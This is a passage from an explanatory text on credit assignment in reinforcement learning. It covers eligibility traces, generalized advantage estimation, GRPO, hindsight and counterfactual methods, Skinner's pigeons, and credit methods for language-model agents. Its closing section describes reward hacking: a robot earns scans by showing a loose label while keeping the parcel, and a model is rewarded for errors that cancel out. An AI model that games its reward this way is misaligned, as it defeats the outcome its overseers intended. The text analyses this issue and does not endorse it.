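This example has only one random event, but in a long episode, every chance event between a state and the end adds to the variance of the Monte Carlo return. Intermediate values of λ therefore often work best. On a random walk through 19 states, a common test problem, they give smaller errors over the first ten episodes than λ = 0 or λ = 1.

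### Recency and responsibility

A trace records when the learner was in a state, but not whether being there helped produce the reward. The same is true of traces for actions. Suppose the learner keeps both kinds, and the scanner can read a label only if the label faces outward. The robot turns the label outward in cell 1 and beeps in cell 3. At the first scan, with λ = 0.8, the beep has a trace of 1 and turning the label has a trace of 0.52, so the useless action gets almost twice as much credit as the necessary one. Pignatelli and colleagues give an example in which the first action alone decides the outcome. On the first successful run, a fading trace gives that action the least credit.

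Further experience can correct this. A run still ends in a scan when the robot turns the label without beeping, but not when it beeps without turning the label. If a table has separate entries for these cases and the robot keeps trying all of them, the estimates end up correct for any λ. But if the early credit makes the robot beep more often, it will produce fewer of the silent runs that would correct that credit.

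In 1984, Sutton explicitly stated the rule that credit goes to past actions "according to how recently they were made". Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, asked what happens if a learner drops this rule. If every action took effect after a known delay, for example, it would seem sensible to give most credit to the actions taken that long ago.

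They tested the simplest such rule, a version of TD(0) that corrects each state's value estimate with the TD error from one step later. The test problem had two states and no rewards, so both true values were 0. At each step, the process stayed in the same state with probability 0.4 and switched with probability 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the estimates diverged whenever they started unequal, even though the learner kept them in a table and evaluated the policy it was following.

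To see why, suppose the estimates are 1 for state A and −1 for state B. The average TD error on leaving A is 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.6) − 1 = −1.18, so A's estimate should go down. The average error on leaving B is +1.18. Because the process usually switches states, the delayed error that reaches A is usually the one from leaving B. That delayed error averages 0.4 × (−1.18) + 0.6 × 1.18 = +0.24, which pushes A's estimate further up.

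Daley and colleagues also proved that any target converges to the true values, under the usual conditions, if its weights on later TD errors never increase with delay. Weighting by recency is therefore a good way to keep bootstrapping stable, even though recency is a poor guide to causes.

A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so the trace instead stores gradients, the directions in which changing the network's weights would raise each past state's value. The weights change during the episode, so the stored gradients go out of date. *From Past to Future* (Gupta, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example in which the outdated gradient points the wrong way, so that a good outcome lowers the value of the state before it. Recomputing the gradient for every past state would fix this, but the computation needed for each update would then grow with the length of the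 episode.

### Crediting routes not taken this time

An ordinary trace covers only the current episode. If a robot opens a door with a key and finds a reward behind it, the trace credits that key but not the spare key in another room, which would have worked just as well.

*Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues, 2021) replaces the current trace with an average. For each state, its method, ET(λ), learns the average trace across all the ways the learner has arrived there. When a TD error occurs in that state, the method uses this average to share out the credit.

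Suppose the corridor has a side entrance, and the robot reaches cell 3 through cell 2 on half its runs and through a side cell on the rest. The scanner is broken at first, and the first scan happens on a run through cell 2. With λ = 0.8, TD(λ) credits cell 2 using a trace of 0.72 and leaves the side cell at 0. ET(λ) uses a trace of about 0.36 for each cell, so with α = 0.5 both cells' values rise by about 0.18.

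Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the methods on a small grid. The learner moved at random, right or down, from the top left corner to the bottom right, where the episode ended. The reward was 1 in a fifth of episodes and 0 in the rest. When the first reward came, in the fifth episode, TD(0) updated only the last square. TD(λ), with λ = 0.9, updated the route taken in that episode, and ET(λ) also updated the routes from the earlier, unrewarded episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, TD(0) learned slowly but steadily, TD(λ) learned faster but with more noise, and ET(λ) was fast and stable.

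They also proved that, when the state contains everything relevant to the future, the expected trace gives the same average update as the ordinary one, with equal or lower variance. The gain is larger when there are more ways to reach the same state. In a problem where the learner entered one of up to 128 parallel chains that all led to the same final state, TD(λ)'s error grew quickly with the number of chains, while ET(λ)'s grew much more slowly. Learning was also faster with expected traces than with ordinary ones on the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

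But the average still measures what usually comes before a state. If the robot beeps on most of its runs to cell 3, the beep has a large expected trace there, even on a run when the robot is silent.

### Raising the probability of actions

So far, the learner has estimated values, and the robot has chosen its actions by comparing them. *Policy-gradient* methods change the probabilities of the actions directly. In the classic version, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE, adjustable numbers θ determine the policy, and after each episode the learner makes this change for every action in it:

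θ ← θ + α G_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)

The last term is the direction in which to change θ so that action a_t becomes more probable in state s_t. The return determines how far to move θ in that direction. After a successful run, the update pushes up the probability of every action in the run, whether or not the action helped.

This can still work, because better actions get bigger pushes on average. For example, suppose the coin-tossing robot starts in cell 3, and a single number θ sets its chance of stepping forward at 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), which is one half when θ = 0. At that point the direction term is +0.5 for stepping forward and −0.5 for waiting. If the robot steps forward at once, its return is 1 and, with α = 1, θ rises by 0.5. If it waits once and then steps forward, the wait has a return of 0.9 and the step has a return of 1, so the two pushes almost cancel and θ changes by −0.45 + 0.5 = +0.05.

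Subtracting a *baseline* from the return makes these changes less erratic. A natural choice is the value of the state, here 0.909, so an action gets credit only when the return that follows is higher than expected.

| Run from cell 3 | Change in θ, using the return | Change in θ, using the return minus 0.909 |
|---|---|---|
| Step forward at once | +0.5 | +0.045 |
| Wait once, then step | +0.05 | +0.05 |
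| Wait twice, then step | −0.355 | +0.10 |
| Average over all possible runs | +0.09 | +0.09 |

The baseline doesn't change the average update to θ, because it is the same for both actions and its effects cancel out over many runs. But without the baseline, a single run can move θ by several times the average amount, or in the wrong direction.

### Generalized advantage estimation

The return minus the state's value is an estimate of the advantage, but it still contains all the luck in the rest of the episode. The same compromise that TD(λ) makes for values also works here. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced the estimate

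Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The advantage estimate Â_t is the λ-return minus V(s_t). A learner can compute it in one backward pass through the episode, since Â_t = δ_t + γλ Â_{t+1}. The value function that supplies the TD errors is called the *critic*.

Suppose the coin-tossing robot starts in cell 1 and steps forward three times in a row, and the critic has the correct values of 0.609, 0.744 and 0.909. The TD errors are then 0.061, 0.074 and 0.091.

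| λ | Advantage of the step in cell 1 | In cell 2 | In cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061 | 0.074 | 0.091 |
| 0.95 | 0.191 | 0.152 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.156 | 0.091 |

With an accurate critic, λ = 0 gives the true advantages. With higher values of λ, the step in cell 1 gets about three times the credit it deserves, because the estimate includes the two lucky tosses that came after it. On other runs the later tosses go badly and the step gets too little credit. With an untrained critic that gives every cell a value of 0, a higher λ works better. The estimate for the step in cell 1 is then 0 with λ = 0 and 0.73 with λ = 0.95.

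The 2015 paper points out that a λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 changes what the learner is estimating even when the critic is perfect. In the paper's experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting point for λ. In experiments in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), lower values of λ led to faster progress early in training, but higher values gave better final results.

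### GRPO and uniform credit

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, combines this estimate with a limit on how far one update can change the policy. Companies commonly used PPO when they began training language models on human preferences. But it requires a critic that can predict the reward for a half-finished answer thousands of tokens long, and Zhang describes training an accurate critic as notoriously difficult.

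GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a checker gives answer i the reward R_i. The advantage of that answer is

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. The group average serves as the baseline.

Suppose a model gives four answers to "What is 17 × 24?", and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The right answers have an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and the wrong ones have −1.

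| Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58; no, 68, so the total is 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 418 | 0 | −1 |
| It's about 400 | 0 | −1 |

The slip "58" in the second answer gets +1, because the answer ended well. The two correct products in the third answer get −1, although only the addition was wrong. *DRACO* (2026), which proposes a finer method, describes the advantage as one multiplier applied to every token. A positive advantage makes each token more likely in its context, and a negative one makes each less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that credit is uniform when the reward depends only on the final output and there is no discounting. GRPO compares whole answers, so its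 calculation doesn't distinguish a decisive step from filler. In terms of traces, γ and λ are both 1, so the trace never fades and later tokens get no more credit than earlier ones.

The size of the advantage depends on the group. If only one of the four answers had been right, it would have received +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Some versions don't divide by σ, which makes the advantages in the worked example +0.5 and −0.5.

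Uniform credit is more reasonable than it looks in the table, because training uses many answers. The first and third answers are identical until the total. If the method weights tokens equally in short and long answers, the +1 and −1 on the shared part cancel, and training pushes only the totals, 408 up and 418 down. Over enough samples, tokens that don't affect the result are pushed up about as often as down. But that takes many samples, and long answers rarely share more than their opening words.

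### The cost on long agent tasks

In a failed agent run, uniform credit penalizes the correct actions along with the wrong one. In successful runs, *ProCAP* (2026) notes that GRPO also rewards harmful turns, and *TACO* (2026) notes that it reinforces tool calls whether or not they contributed to the success. Zhang links the resulting noise to the "echo trap" that other researchers have reported, in which agents trained with one reward per run start repeating themselves.

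The group baseline causes a second problem. If every run in a group fails, or every run succeeds, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a hard task will fail all eight attempts in a group about 66% of the time.

*T1* (2026) describes an agent for long command-line tasks that was trained with GRPO before its developers settled on PPO with a full-size critic. Besides the empty groups and the shared advantage, the paper cites the need to repeat each task as a reason for the switch. If each update has capacity for 512 runs, GRPO with groups of eight covers only 64 different tasks, while PPO can cover 512. The paper argues that using the group baseline instead of a critic saves computation on single-turn problems, but that the computation the baseline requires grows with the length of the task, while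 a critic's is bounded.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) measured how much better an agent does on long tasks when credit varies by turn. The agents answered hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Plain GRPO, which credits every turn in a run equally, raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 10.8% to 33.3%. The paper's method, which gives more weight to turns the model itself cites as important and adjusts those weights by comparing runs, reached 47.0%.

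Part of that gain comes from letting the model summarize its history when its context fills up, not from how the method assigns credit. SUPO is a fairer comparison because it also uses summaries but gives every token the same advantage. It scored 36.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SUPO scored 32.1% and the new method scored 40.6%. The test had only 83 questions, so the new method's lead was about eight questions with the larger model and seven with the smaller one. The smaller model also took almost three times as many turns with the new method as with SUPO, which may account for some of its improvement.

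Varying credit by turn doesn't help if the credit goes to the wrong turns. When Yin and colleagues applied their weights to randomly chosen turns, the smaller model scored 32.5%, about the same as with uniform credit. On GAIA, a set of research questions they tested with a different model, plain GRPO scored 34.3% and beat two of the three methods that varied credit by turn. One of those two, GiGPO, scored 13.3%, well below the 23.4% the model scored before training.

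## Credit for events that did not cause the reward

The robot in the earlier example turns the label outward in cell 1, so that the scanner can read it, and beeps in cell 3. Suppose a lamp above the scanner also lights up whenever a parcel with a readable label enters cell 3. The reward comes after all of these events, but only turning the label helps cause it.

An event can receive credit for different reasons. *Recency credit* goes to whatever happened shortly before the reward. *Predictive credit* goes to whatever the reward tends to follow. *Causal credit* goes to an action to the extent that a different action in the same situation would have changed the result.

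| Event | Trace at the scan (λ = 0.8) | Does it predict a scan? | Would changing it change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the label in cell 1 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp lighting up in cell 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Beeping in cell 3 | 1 | No more than silence does | No |

A state's value is a forecast of future reward, and the lamp improves that forecast, so the lamp's high value is reasonable. But it would be a mistake for the robot to learn to switch the lamp on.

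In *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Griffiths compare recency credit to the fallacy *post hoc, ergo propter hoc* ("after it, therefore because of it"), and say this criticism applies to both TD learning and eligibility traces. The criticism is a little harsh, because further experience can correct early errors, but it describes early learning well.

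The causal definition comes from philosophy. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) traces it to David Hume and David Lewis: an event A causes a later event B if B would not have happened without A. For a learner, the natural measure is a difference in expected return:

C(s, a) = E[G | take a in s] − E[G | take a′ in s]

Here a′ is an alternative action, and the learner follows the same policy after either one. If a′ is a fresh draw from the learner's policy, C(s, a) is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). A learner with accurate advantages therefore already has a form of causal credit, but accurate advantages are hard to estimate from limited experience. An advantage is also an average over many runs, which can differ from what mattered in a particular run.

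### A lucky win, an early key and an inseparable pair

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) begins with two people who each buy a lottery ticket, only one of whom wins the million-dollar prize. If a ticket costs $1 and has a one in two million chance of winning, buying one loses 50 cents on average. But the winner could not have won without a ticket, so on that occasion the purchase caused a gain of $999,999. The paper splits a return into the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of chance. Compared with not buying, the winner's purchase then gets −$0.50 and the draw gets +$999,999.50. A learner that credited the whole gain to the purchase would buy more tickets.

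Recency credit also fails when effects are delayed, because it gives too little credit to the event that caused the reward. Suppose the robot can pick up a key, and a conveyor then carries the robot for 20 steps to a locked door, whatever it does on the way. The reward is behind the door. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the key's trace is 0.0014 when the reward comes, while a beep on the last step has a trace near 1. The key's causal credit is 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, and the beep's is 0. Arumugam and Griffiths describe a standard test with the same structure, in which the agent sees a weather forecast, decides whether to take an umbrella, makes a long series of choices that don't matter, and then may meet rain.

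If the robot's sensors don't show whether it has the key, the first stretch of conveyor looks the same with or without it, so one-step TD passes back the same value in both cases and the key gets no credit. A Monte Carlo learner can still find the difference, though its estimates are noisier.

When two events always occur together, passive data cannot show which one caused the reward, however much of it there is. Suppose one motor both turns the label and sounds the beep. Every run then has both events or neither, so the data fit equally well whether all the credit goes to the label or to the beep. Unplugging the beeper and checking whether the reward still comes would show which event matters. Crediting the wrong event is harmless as long as one motor controls both, but not on a robot that controls them separately.

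Zhang proves the stronger result that data can leave even the sign of an action's effect unknown. Suppose the scanner has two modes, A and B, that are equally common and not recorded in the log. The robot senses the mode and always shows the matching side of the label, so every parcel scans. If side A would scan in either mode and side B only in mode B, showing side A instead of side B raises the chance of a scan by ½ on average. The logs would be the same if side B worked in both modes and side A only in mode A, but then showing side A would lower the chance by ½.

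### Superstition in pigeons

Some of the earliest evidence of misplaced credit came from experiments on animals. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper supplied food for 5 seconds at regular intervals, often every 15 seconds, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers could agree on how often it occurred. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage.

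Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. A bird happened to be turning when the food came, so it turned more often, which made it more likely to be turning when food next came. Skinner called this a kind of superstition because the bird behaved as if its movement produced the food.

A simple Q-learner can do the same thing. Suppose it chooses between turning and standing still, food worth 1 always follows, both estimates start at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.5. If the learner happens to turn first, its estimate for turning rises to 0.5 while the estimate for standing stays at 0. A learner that always picks the higher estimate then turns forever, and each meal moves its estimate for turning closer to 1. If it sometimes chose at random, it would learn that standing is also worth 1 and that it has no reason to prefer turning. Under this explanation, any movement can become a habit,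 and different birds should develop different ones.

In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag reported what pigeons did second by second between feedings, on schedules that included food every 12 seconds. Early in the interval, the birds did various things, such as turning or walking along a wall. As feeding time approached, their behavior became much more alike, and most of them pecked. Early in training, the birds had usually had their heads in the hopper opening when the food came, so accidental reinforcement should have strengthened that behavior, but pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that expecting food brings out behavior the species already has for dealing with food.

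Accidental reinforcement may still occur in some cases. In a 1987 experiment by Koichi Ono, students received points at times that had nothing to do with their actions, and a small minority developed persistent rituals. One jumped repeatedly to touch the ceiling, which is hard to explain as an instinctive response to expecting points.

### Raccoons that wouldn't let go of coins

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for shows and advertising, reported a different problem in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They rewarded a raccoon with food for putting coins into a box. It was reluctant to let go of a single coin, and when given two, it spent seconds and even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without dropping them. Pigs that had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" did well at first, but over a period of weeks they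 began dropping the coins, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. One pig eventually took about 10 minutes to carry four coins about 6 feet and was not getting enough to eat.

The Brelands called the animals' change in behavior *instinctive drift*. Raccoons rub and rinse their food, and pigs root for theirs. TD learning can explain why the coin became valuable, since it reliably came before food. The animals then treated the coin as they treat food. Recency credit doesn't explain the drift, because the rubbing delayed the food, and an action that only causes delay, like waiting in the corridor, has a negative advantage.

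The Brelands had trained thousands of animals, but their paper describes cases without control groups. A more controlled study by Robert Boakes and colleagues in 1978 supports their observations. Rats that had to drop a ball bearing into a hole for food came to mouth and paw it before letting go.

### Pecking that cancels the food

David and Harriet Williams's 1969 experiment tested the role of instinct most directly. Other researchers had shown that if a key lights up for several seconds before each feeding, pigeons start to peck it, although they would get the food anyway. In the Williamses' experiment, the key lit up for 6 seconds and food followed unless the bird pecked the key, which turned off the light and canceled the food. Most of the birds still pecked on many trials, losing the food each time.

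Accidental reinforcement can't easily explain this, because food never directly followed a peck. A Q-learner that tried both actions would learn a value of 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking, and would almost stop pecking. TD learning does explain why the light becomes valuable, but the pecking itself seems to be an inborn response to a signal for food. In 1973 Herbert Jenkins and Bruce Moore found that pigeons made eating movements when they pecked a key that signaled food, and drinking movements when they pecked one that signaled water.

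Federico Sanabria and colleagues found in 2006 that canceling the food when the bird pecks does reduce pecking. *The Misbehavior of Value and the Discipline of the Will* (2006), by Peter Dayan, Yael Niv and colleagues, proposed a model that combines instinct with learning from consequences. In a simplified version, the logarithm of the odds of a peck is 4V − 2, where V is the value of the lit key. The 4 represents the pull of instinct, and the 2 what the bird has learned about the benefit of holding back. If the bird pecks on a fraction p of trials, it gets food on the rest, so V = 1 − p. The only steady solution is p = 0.5. More pecking would mean less food, which would lower V and weaken the urge to peck. Without the instinct, the bird would peck on only 12% of trials.

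| Observation | What TD learning can explain | What instinct has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Skinner's rituals | A useless habit that persists because the bird rarely tries anything else | Nothing, if the movements really are arbitrary |
| Pecking before timed food | Food becoming more expected as its time approaches | Pecking as the common response |
| Raccoons and pigs with coins | The coins becoming valuable | Rubbing and rooting that delay the food |
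| Pecking that cancels food | The lit key becoming valuable | Pecking despite its cost |

Only the first row is clearly a failure of credit assignment. In the last two, the animal's values may be fairly accurate, but they don't fully control what it does.

### Hindsight credit assignment

One way to find out which actions mattered is to start from a result and ask which actions were unusually common in the runs that reached it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, measure this with the ratio

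h(a | s, s′) / π(a | s)

The denominator is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The numerator is the probability that the learner took a in s, given that the run later reached s′. If a had no effect on reaching s′, these are equal and the ratio is 1. The ratio is higher if a helped and lower if a got in the way. The action value is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σ_{k≥1} γ^k × h(a | s, s_k) / π(a | s) × r_k ]

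where s_k and r_k are the state and reward k steps later. The average covers all runs from s under the policy, including those in which the learner took a different first action. One run can therefore inform the values of actions the learner didn't take.

For example, suppose the robot turns the label outward in cell 1 on a quarter of its runs and beeps in cell 2 on half of them. Its state includes which way the label faces but not whether the robot has beeped. It always steps forward to the scanner.

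| Choice | Probability under the policy | Probability in runs that ended in a scan | Ratio | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the label, in cell 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Leave the label, in cell 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beep, in cell 2 with the label outward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stay silent, in cell 2 with the label outward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

The reward is worth 0.81 from cell 1. A quarter of the runs earn it, and the formula multiplies it by 4, which gives 0.25 × 4 × 0.81 = 0.81 for turning the label. Beeping and silence have the same value, so the beep's advantage is 0.

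A second version conditions on the return instead of a later state. It estimates the advantage of the action taken as (1 − π/h) × G. For turning the label, this gives (1 − 0.25) × 0.81 = 0.61, which matches Q − V = 0.81 − 0.20.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small problems, averaging over 100 training runs. In one problem, each state in a chain offered a shortcut straight to the goal. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, ordinary methods had few examples to learn from, but the state version could also learn from the long routes, so it learned faster. In another, the first choice decided the final reward and the states in between looked identical, so learning by bootstrapping failed. When the researchers added random rewards along the way, the state version was the most robust, while the return version did no better than an ordinary policy gradient because it had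 to model the noise. In a third problem, the agent couldn't see which of two states its action had led to, so the state version had nothing useful to condition on, and only the return version beat the ordinary method.

The ratio's accuracy depends on the estimate of h. A learner usually trains a classifier to guess the earlier action from the earlier and later states. If the first three successful runs all include a beep, which happens by chance one time in eight, the estimate of h is 1 and the beep's ratio is 2, so the learner again credits the beep for reward it did not cause. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists how to learn these probabilities efficiently from limited data as an open question.

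### Counterfactual contribution analysis

Hindsight credit has another weakness, even when h is exact. Suppose the robot's state also records whether it has beeped. After a beep, every later state shows that the robot beeped, so h = 1 and the ratio is 2. In a successful run with a beep, the estimate is 1.8 for beeping and 0 for silence. In a successful silent run, these values are reversed. The estimates for each action average to the correct 0.9, but each run strongly favors whichever action the robot took.

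In 2023 Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, proposed counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA) to fix this. It conditions on the reward, or on a learned description of the rewarding event, instead of the full state. An action's contribution to a rewarding event u is

w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

For the robot, u is a successful scan. Half of the successful runs include a beep, and the policy beeps with probability 0.5 on any run, so the contribution of the beep is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. The contribution is zero in every run, so the beep adds no noise to the update. For turning the label, the contribution is 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. Meulemans and colleagues showed that conditioning on states makes hindsight credit behave more like REINFORCE in many environments, and that their version has lower variance. But *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) points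 out that the method still needs a learned model for its counterfactual estimates, so errors in the model become errors in the credit.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses hindsight information in the baseline to remove the effect of luck from credit. Suppose a power cut disables the scanner on one run in ten. With an ordinary baseline of 0.9, every action on such a run gets an advantage of −0.9. If the baseline also takes the power cut into account, it is 0 on that run, and so is each action's advantage. This works only if the extra information reveals nothing about the robot's choice. A baseline that included the scan would always equal the return, and every advantage would be 0.

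### Dividing credit within one run

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, describe a harder test, in which an agent first chooses at random between two branches. In the skill branch, the agent's last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while in the luck branch a coin flip determines it regardless of what the agent does. They argue that both the first and last actions deserve more credit after a win by skill than after a win by luck. The advantage does give the last action more credit after a win by skill, but it gives the first action 0 in both branches, because an agent acting at random wins half the time in either.

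Their method takes a finished run and works out what would have happened, on average, if fresh draws from the policy had replaced some of its actions. It then divides the total effect using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among people who earned it together. With only two actions, a win by skill works out as follows:

- Replacing only the last action lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.5.
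- Replacing only the first lowers it to 0.75, because half the time the agent picks the same branch again.
- Replacing both lowers it to 0.5.

The first action's effect is 0.25 when it is replaced first and 0 when it is replaced second, so its share is the average, 0.125. The last action gets 0.375. Each action in the luck branch gets an average of 0 over both results of the coin.

The first action may not deserve this extra credit. An ordinary learner first improves its last action in the skill branch, and the first action's advantage then becomes positive without it. The Shapley method therefore mainly speeds up learning. Li and colleagues reported faster learning than with earlier methods, some of which failed to learn at all, but only in small problems where a table can hold every state.

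### Comparing steps in language-model agents

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published from January 2024 to July 2026. Zhang argues that many of the scores these papers use, such as those from critics and AI judges, are predictions and shouldn't count as causal credit until someone has checked them against an experiment. The experiment must restore the exact situation before a step, try different actions, and continue in the same way after each. Feeding the earlier text back into the model doesn't restore the situation if a website or database has changed since.

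Running extra attempts from every step would take a lot of compute. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which instead uses comparisons that already exist in the data. Agents working on the same task often return to the same web page or room. The method groups the actions taken there and compares their discounted returns.

In the paper's shopping example, one agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. Another agent goes to the next page of results and fails. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the purchase comes one step after the correct click.

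| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Return minus the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Click the right item | 0.9 | +0.357 |
| Click the wrong item, then go back | 0.729 | +0.186 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.543 |

The ranking is sensible, although the wrong click still gets positive credit because its run recovered. Going to the next page also gets all the blame for whatever went wrong afterward. With more visits to the same page, the effects of later steps would average out. GiGPO adds this step-level advantage to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole run.

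Feng and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated store. Over three training runs each, the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation had these average success rates:

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 67.4% |
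| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% |

GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second in a six-minute iteration. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the step groups contained more than one visit, which is ideal for the method. If no state repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO, which should keep it from doing worse. But in Yin and colleagues' comparison, it scored far below GRPO on the GAIA research questions, so poorly matched states may substantially hurt its performance.

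*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps both of GiGPO's signals but changes the mix at each step:

A_t = (1 − λ_t) A_t^run + λ_t A_t^step, with λ_t = min(0.5 + 0.25 c_t, 1)

This λ_t is a mixing weight, unrelated to traces. The score c_t measures how improbable the model's response was, relative to the average for that run. A typical response has c_t = 1 and gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison. A response twice as surprising gets all of its credit from that comparison.

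With the smaller model on ALFWorld, the method reached 96.9% success, against 93.1% for the best fixed mix. Shuffling the scores among the steps of each run reduced success to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which weight. But these figures come from one trained model per setting, at the checkpoint with the best validation score. Surprise also doesn't measure causation. In a follow-up test, the model's actions varied more at high-scoring steps, which shows that it might have acted differently there but not that the result would have changed.

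### Credit for single tokens

An agent's response usually contains a long stretch of reasoning and a short command. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Resolving Action Bottleneck* that commands made up only 4% of the tokens in one puzzle game. In training, they gave reasoning tokens less weight and uncertain command tokens more. Success rose by an average of 17 percentage points over PPO and 35 over GRPO. The gain over GRPO came partly from reducing the collapses in performance that often occurred late in GRPO training.

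He and colleagues justify the weights with a correlation. Uncertainty in the command tokens was higher on tasks where the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, but uncertainty in the reasoning tokens showed no such pattern. Even without this correlation, the reasoning may well have affected the result by determining which command the model wrote.

In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead try to estimate the value of every partial answer accurately. Their critic receives up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each with a mark, so it can recognize where an unfinished answer resembles attempts that succeeded or failed. The model being trained never receives these attempts.

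A token's credit is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the change in the estimated chance of success. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so with accurate values this difference equals the token's advantage. Suppose that in the earlier answer to 17 × 24, the chance of success is 0.8 before the slip "58", falls to 0.3 after it, rises to 0.85 after "no, 68" and ends at 1. The slip then gets −0.5, the correction +0.55 and the rest +0.15, whereas GRPO gave all of them +1.

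Manvi and colleagues checked the critic's value estimates at nine points in each of 16 answers. They had the model finish the answer eight times from each point and compared the success rate with the critic's estimate.

| Part of the answer | Error without other attempts | Error with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

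These are squared errors, and with eight continuations per point, sampling noise alone can contribute up to about 0.03. The improvement in the first two rows is much larger than that.

The critic's input must not include the answer it is evaluating. When Manvi and colleagues included that answer and its mark, the critic repeated the mark at every token, like the baseline that included the scan. Its training error fell to zero, but its estimates became useless for assigning credit to tokens.

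A model with 1.7 billion parameters was then trained on 1,024 new answers and tested on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. It scored 9.5% before training and 19.0% after training with GRPO.

| Critic used with PPO | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| Sees other attempts | 16.6% | 29.3% |

The better critic helped only when λ = 0, where credit depends entirely on the critic. The new method also scored highest on three other mathematics tests, 2 to 12 percentage points above GRPO.

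This is strong evidence that accurate token-level credit can speed up learning, but Manvi and colleagues tested only one small model, on mathematics problems with right or wrong answers. The critic had also been trained beforehand on a large collection of marked answers, which GRPO did not use. Because the critic stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't show whether its values would remain accurate as the model changed over a long training run.

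### Accurate credit for the wrong reward

Better causal credit can stop a robot from beeping for no reason, but it can't correct the reward. When the robot shows the scanner a loose label and keeps the parcel, showing the label does cause the scan. Hindsight credit, COCOA and Shapley values would correctly credit it, and a perfectly controlled experiment would confirm that effect.

Li and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward with their method leaves the best policy unchanged, which is reassuring if the reward is right. But if the best policy for earning scans is to keep the parcels, keeping them is still the best policy after the reward is redistributed.

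The same applies when a mathematics checker marks only the final answer. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, the second mistake raises its chance of a correct mark, so an accurate critic gives that mistake positive credit. Avoiding this would require marks that depend on the reasoning, just as the robot would require a reward that depends on the recipient getting the parcel.

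## When the rewarded event is not the wanted outcome

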